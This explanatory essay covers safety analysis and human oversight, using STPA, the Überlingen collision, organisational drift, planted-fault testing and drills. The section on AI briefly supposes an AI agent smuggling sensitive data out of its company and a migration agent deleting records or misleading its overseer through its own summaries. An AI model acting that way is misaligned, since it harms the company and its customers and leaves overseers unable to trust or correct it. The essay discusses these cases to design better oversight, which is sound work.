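The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches in its landing gear did not register its weight. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, therefore did not deploy. The pilots assumed they had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

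Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), represents an organisation as a hierarchy of controllers, which can be people, committees or computers. Each controller can give certain commands to the level below, receives feedback from it, and has a picture of what it controls, called a process model. Thomas (2013) writes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often happen when this picture is wrong. For example, the clinical lead who can suspend the haemorrhage tool gets his feedback from a dashboard that hides the tool's weakness on subdural haemorrhages, so his picture of the tool is wrong even though nothing has broken.

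An analysis has four steps, which Thomas (2020) sets out in *STPA Introduction*. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw the hierarchy of controllers, work out how each command could be unsafe, and then look for the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe command. In the third step they check every command against four possibilities:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example: telling an aircraft to descend |
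|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Two aircraft stay on course to collide |
| Someone gives it when it is harmful | The aircraft descends into the path of another |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The aircraft no longer has time to get clear |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The aircraft levels off too high or descends too far |

The method can also change where people look for a remedy. Leveson and Thomas describe a university's flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. Pilots kept pressing the brakes because the simulator did not show the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft comes to a stop. The best solution was to give them that feedback, rather than train them to be gentler or buy stronger pedals.

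Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took less time and money. But they wrote the handbook to promote the method, and left out references to the supporting studies. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so an organisation that finds 200 still has to decide which to deal with first.

### Two aircraft over Lake Constance

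On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was controlling both aircraft from its Zurich centre. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the night's events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one went to rest at about 21:15 UTC, as was usual on quiet nights. The other had to direct all the traffic in Zurich's airspace and carry out some of the supervisor's duties. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen. Neither man had known about this flight when the first went to rest. The Airbus used a different radio frequency, so the remaining controller had to keep moving between two workstations.

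Technicians changing the radar system that night had put it into a reduced mode, which removed the visual warning that two aircraft were getting too close. The controller did not realise the warning was gone. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and a fault in the backup line kept the controller from reaching Friedrichshafen. His attempts to get through took up time.

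| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A warning alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, whose centre then tries 11 times to phone Zurich |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which an ordinary instruction would have kept the aircraft the required distance apart |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | On-board systems tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
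| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The on-board system, TCAS, warns pilots of a collision and issues instructions for avoiding it. When two aircraft both have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS instruction. In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander answered, "He is guiding us down," and the crew kept following the controller.

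In STPA's terms, the controller gave his instruction too late. It would still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, and TCAS would probably have prevented it if the Tupolev had climbed. But the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS, so both descended. The controller also stopped watching too soon. He saw the Tupolev begin to descend, thought he had solved the problem, and went back to the Airbus. TCAS did not send its advice to the ground, and his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he still believed the Boeing was at its original height.

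### What could an analysis have found beforehand?

Drawing Zurich's night shift as a hierarchy of controllers would have shown that nobody was checking the controller who was awake. Skyguide's rules for working alone by day required a supervisor to look in frequently and made other controllers available to help. At night, the lone controller was also the acting supervisor, and his colleague was resting out of earshot.

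There had also been warnings. In May 2001, aircraft under the same controller's direction had come too close to each other while he was working alone. Two other near misses at Zurich had involved controllers working alone under the daytime rules. Swiss investigators and the regulator had questioned the practice, but Skyguide did not assess the risk objectively and replied that the practice was common in other countries.

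An analysis could also have shown how much feedback the technical work would remove. Managers had issued a memo about the reduced radar mode, but it did not spell out that the visual warning would disappear, and it did not mention the telephones. Neither controller had read the instructions. Nobody told the neighbouring centres about the work, and Skyguide's safety unit did not know about it, although company policy called for a safety assessment of such changes. Two people in the control room could have helped, but the controller did not know why they were there. If someone had listed every source of information he relied on and crossed out those the work would affect, the loss of feedback would have been hard to miss.

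The conflict between the controller and TCAS was foreseeable too. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes conflicting commands and missing communication between two controllers among the standard causes that analysts look for. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. Yet the international rules still did not make clear which to obey. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main way to avoid collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, and that Zurich always have at least two controllers on active duty. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision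 avoids criticism*.

These weaknesses are much easier to pick out once the outcome is known. In June 2002 they would have been a few items on a long list, most of which never hurt anyone. An independent audit in December 2000 had found no critical safety problems. Even after the accident, the BFU judged that the reduced radar was good enough for safe operation and that one controller could generally have handled three aircraft. Nobody could have predicted the late Airbus or the fault in the backup telephone line, but analysts needed only to ask what would happen if two aircraft converged while the lone controller was busy with something else.

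Investigators can limit hindsight by working out what each person knew at the time. In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) rebuilt the timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. A stricter test is to have people analyse a system without telling them that it has had an accident. Leveson and Thomas say that in some such tests only STPA found the cause. Results from these blind tests are better evidence than any analysis of a famous accident, including Johnson's, but their value depends on how many tests there were and how many false leads the analysts produced.

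### How a safe arrangement wears away

At Skyguide, the practice of having one person control the whole of Zurich's airspace at night developed without anyone deciding on it. The night shift originally had three controllers, so that two could work while the third took a break. On quiet nights the third began to take a longer break. Staff shortages then reduced the shift to two, but the long breaks continued, leaving one person at the screens. Managers knew about this and tolerated it for years.

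The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described this kind of change in 1997. In his model, people can vary how they work within three limits, set by what the organisation can afford, what workload is acceptable and what is safe. Managers try to cut costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the safety limit, even if everyone involved is sensible and well-meaning.

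People notice savings in money or effort at once, but they may not notice a loss of safety for years. Suppose that leaving one controller alone leads to a serious accident on one night in 5,000. The chance of having had no such accident is 93 per cent after a year and still 69 per cent after five years. Staff could reasonably feel that experience had proved the arrangement safe. Rasmussen thought that several safeguards could make this worse, because when people neglect one, the others usually prevent any visible harm. At Zurich the absence of a second controller mattered little on most nights, and the visual warning gave some protection until the technicians switched it off.

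He recommended making the limits of safe operation visible to the people who work near them, because a safety campaign counters drift only while it lasts. But his account doesn't measure how fast an organisation is drifting or how close it is to an accident. Almost any history can look like drift after a disaster, and some departures from written procedure are improvements. An organisation can still check for drift by comparing its procedures with what people do. At Zurich, someone could have visited the control room at two in the morning and counted the controllers. A company whose engineers once read all of an AI agent's code, and now read only the parts that fail a test, could record each such change and ask who agreed to it.

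### Applying the method to AI

Analysts can apply STPA to an AI system during design or after deployment. In 2023, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues applied it, together with an older method, to image-generating models. They found hazards in the interactions among models, users and development teams that they would have missed by examining a model alone. More recently, analysts used STPA to examine a proposed safety case for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might smuggle out sensitive data. They found possible causes of such a leak that a less structured review might have missed. Because the agent was hypothetical, the exercise can't show whether addressing those causes would have prevented any harm.

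Suppose an employee can pause the agent that is moving a company's records to a new database. Applying the method reveals four ways this could go wrong, none of which a stop button alone would prevent. She may fail to pause the agent because she doesn't know it has begun to alter records that customers are using. She may pause it halfway, when neither database is complete. She may pause it too late, after it has deleted the originals. Or she may let it resume before anyone has fixed the fault.

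The drawing would also show where her information comes from. If she learns about the agent's work only from the agent's summaries, she will share any mistaken belief it has about the task. She needs at least one source that the agent can't alter, such as the database log. The method is also harder to apply to AI agents, because analysts have to list the commands each controller can give, and an agent that writes its own programs can do things that nobody listed. Analysts may do better to start with the losses they most want to prevent and ask which permissions would let the agent cause them.

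### A form for describing oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer a simpler tool, a template that an organisation fills in to describe its oversight. The organisation first describes the task, the AI system, its users and their organisational setting. For each layer of oversight, it then describes the overseers' purpose, tools, skills and authority, and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The template requires specific answers, such as how the organisation's warning tools could fail.

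Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four cases:

- *Hiring.* Software scores job applicants from recorded interviews, but it may misjudge people whose first language is not English or whose recordings are poor. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches for patterns across groups, and compliance officers judge whether the scores are fair. Filling in the template revealed that responsibility could become diffuse between two of the designated overseers. The manager might assume that the technician would notice unfair scores, for instance, while the technician waited for the manager to report one.
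- *Air traffic control.* Controllers and their supervisors oversee software that predicts flight paths and conflicts. The completed template lists heavy workload and an unclear division of responsibility between controller and supervisor as risks.
- *Automated insulin delivery.* The wearer oversees a pump that adjusts insulin according to a glucose sensor. The warnings depend on the same sensor, so one bad reading could both cause a wrong dose and keep the alarm silent. The wearer can guard against this common-cause failure with a finger-prick test.
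- *Reading head scans.* The hospital may send some scans to an outside company that uses a different AI system. In that case, a safety officer who monitors only the hospital's own tool would not see the other system's mistakes.

In the hiring case, the organisation could fix the problem by writing down which overseer must act, and at what error rate. This is much easier to do before the software is in use than after a rejected applicant has sued.

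The trials showed that the template prompts useful questions, but did not show that answering them improves oversight. Gaube and colleagues also found that good answers required people with different kinds of expertise. A template filled in from a staff rota can repeat the rota's errors. Someone who completed it for Zurich from the official schedule would have wrongly recorded two controllers at night. In their air traffic example, Gaube and colleagues say that oversight almost never becomes impossible, because many centres have basic backup systems for landing aircraft safely. Zurich's backup radar worked that night, but nobody was free to watch the relevant part of the screen.

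### Planting faults

Analysis on paper can show where an overseer might fail, but an organisation also has to find out how often its overseers do fail. Langer and colleagues propose measuring how many erroneous outputs overseers detect and override. This is difficult when errors are rare and nobody knows which outputs are wrong.

Airports test baggage screeners by using software to add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The screener learns afterwards that the image was fake. This measures the share of planted threats that each screener catches. Cymek notes that it is also meant to help screeners catch real threats, which are extremely rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. This supports the idea that people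 find targets more reliably when they see them more often, but it doesn't show how much planted images improve detection of real threats at an airport. Some of the improvement may come from people raising the alarm more readily, which also causes more false alarms.

A small number of planted faults gives only a rough measure of how well an overseer detects faults. If she catches 40 out of 50, her true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault that the testers thought of planting. If the planted faults look slightly artificial, overseers may learn to recognise them and still miss real ones.

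Planted images also test only one part of the job. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. An image added to an X-ray picture can't reveal a poor body search, or a supervisor who waves through a bag that a screener has flagged. An organisation that uses AI should therefore sometimes follow a planted fault through to the person with the power to stop the system. It must also make sure that the planted fault can do no harm if nobody catches it.

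### Drills

A drill tests whether people can take over when something goes wrong, how long they need, and whether they know whom to call. Zurich's controllers had little chance to find this out. Their annual checks were open-book multiple-choice tests, and their refresher courses included no comprehensive simulator training for emergencies. Several did not fully understand what they lost in the reduced radar mode. A simulated night shift with the telephones off and an unexpected arrival might have shown this within an hour.

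But people can rehearse only the emergencies that someone has thought of. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, but never with a controller giving the opposite instruction. The Tupolev's crew had learned about TCAS only in a classroom.

People also tend to do better in a drill than in a real emergency, because in a drill they know something is about to happen. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on events such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded well when the events came as they had practised them in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same events came unexpectedly. An organisation will therefore learn more from a drill if staff don't know when it will happen or what it will involve. Unannounced drills can be dangerous on a live system, so the organisation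 may have to run them in a simulator or on a copy.

### Records of overrides

Many systems already record whether a person accepted or rejected each recommendation. In the air traffic example by Gaube and colleagues, developers use these records to look for faults in the software. A cluster of rejections at one hospital, or after an update, can reveal a problem that no single overseer would notice. The records are easy to collect and cover real work instead of a test.

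Like the approval rates for AI agents, override rates don't show how well people judged. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined more than 150,000 computer warnings given to doctors prescribing drugs to outpatients. The doctors overrode about half. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides in detail and judged only about half of those appropriate, so poor warnings and careless doctors both seem to have played a part.

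A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose overseers correct 40 of every 1,000 outputs in January and only 10 in June, and all their corrections are right. Planted faults can help to explain the fall, as long as they are about as hard to spot as real ones:

| | January | June, if the AI has improved | June, if people have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections per 1,000 outputs | 40 | 10 | 10 |
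| Share of planted faults caught | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated real faults per 1,000 outputs | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Estimated faults missed per 1,000 outputs | 10 | 2.5 | 40 |

In the last column, the system is as faulty as it was in January, and four times as many faults are getting through. A manager who saw only the top row might still conclude that the developers had improved the system in both cases.
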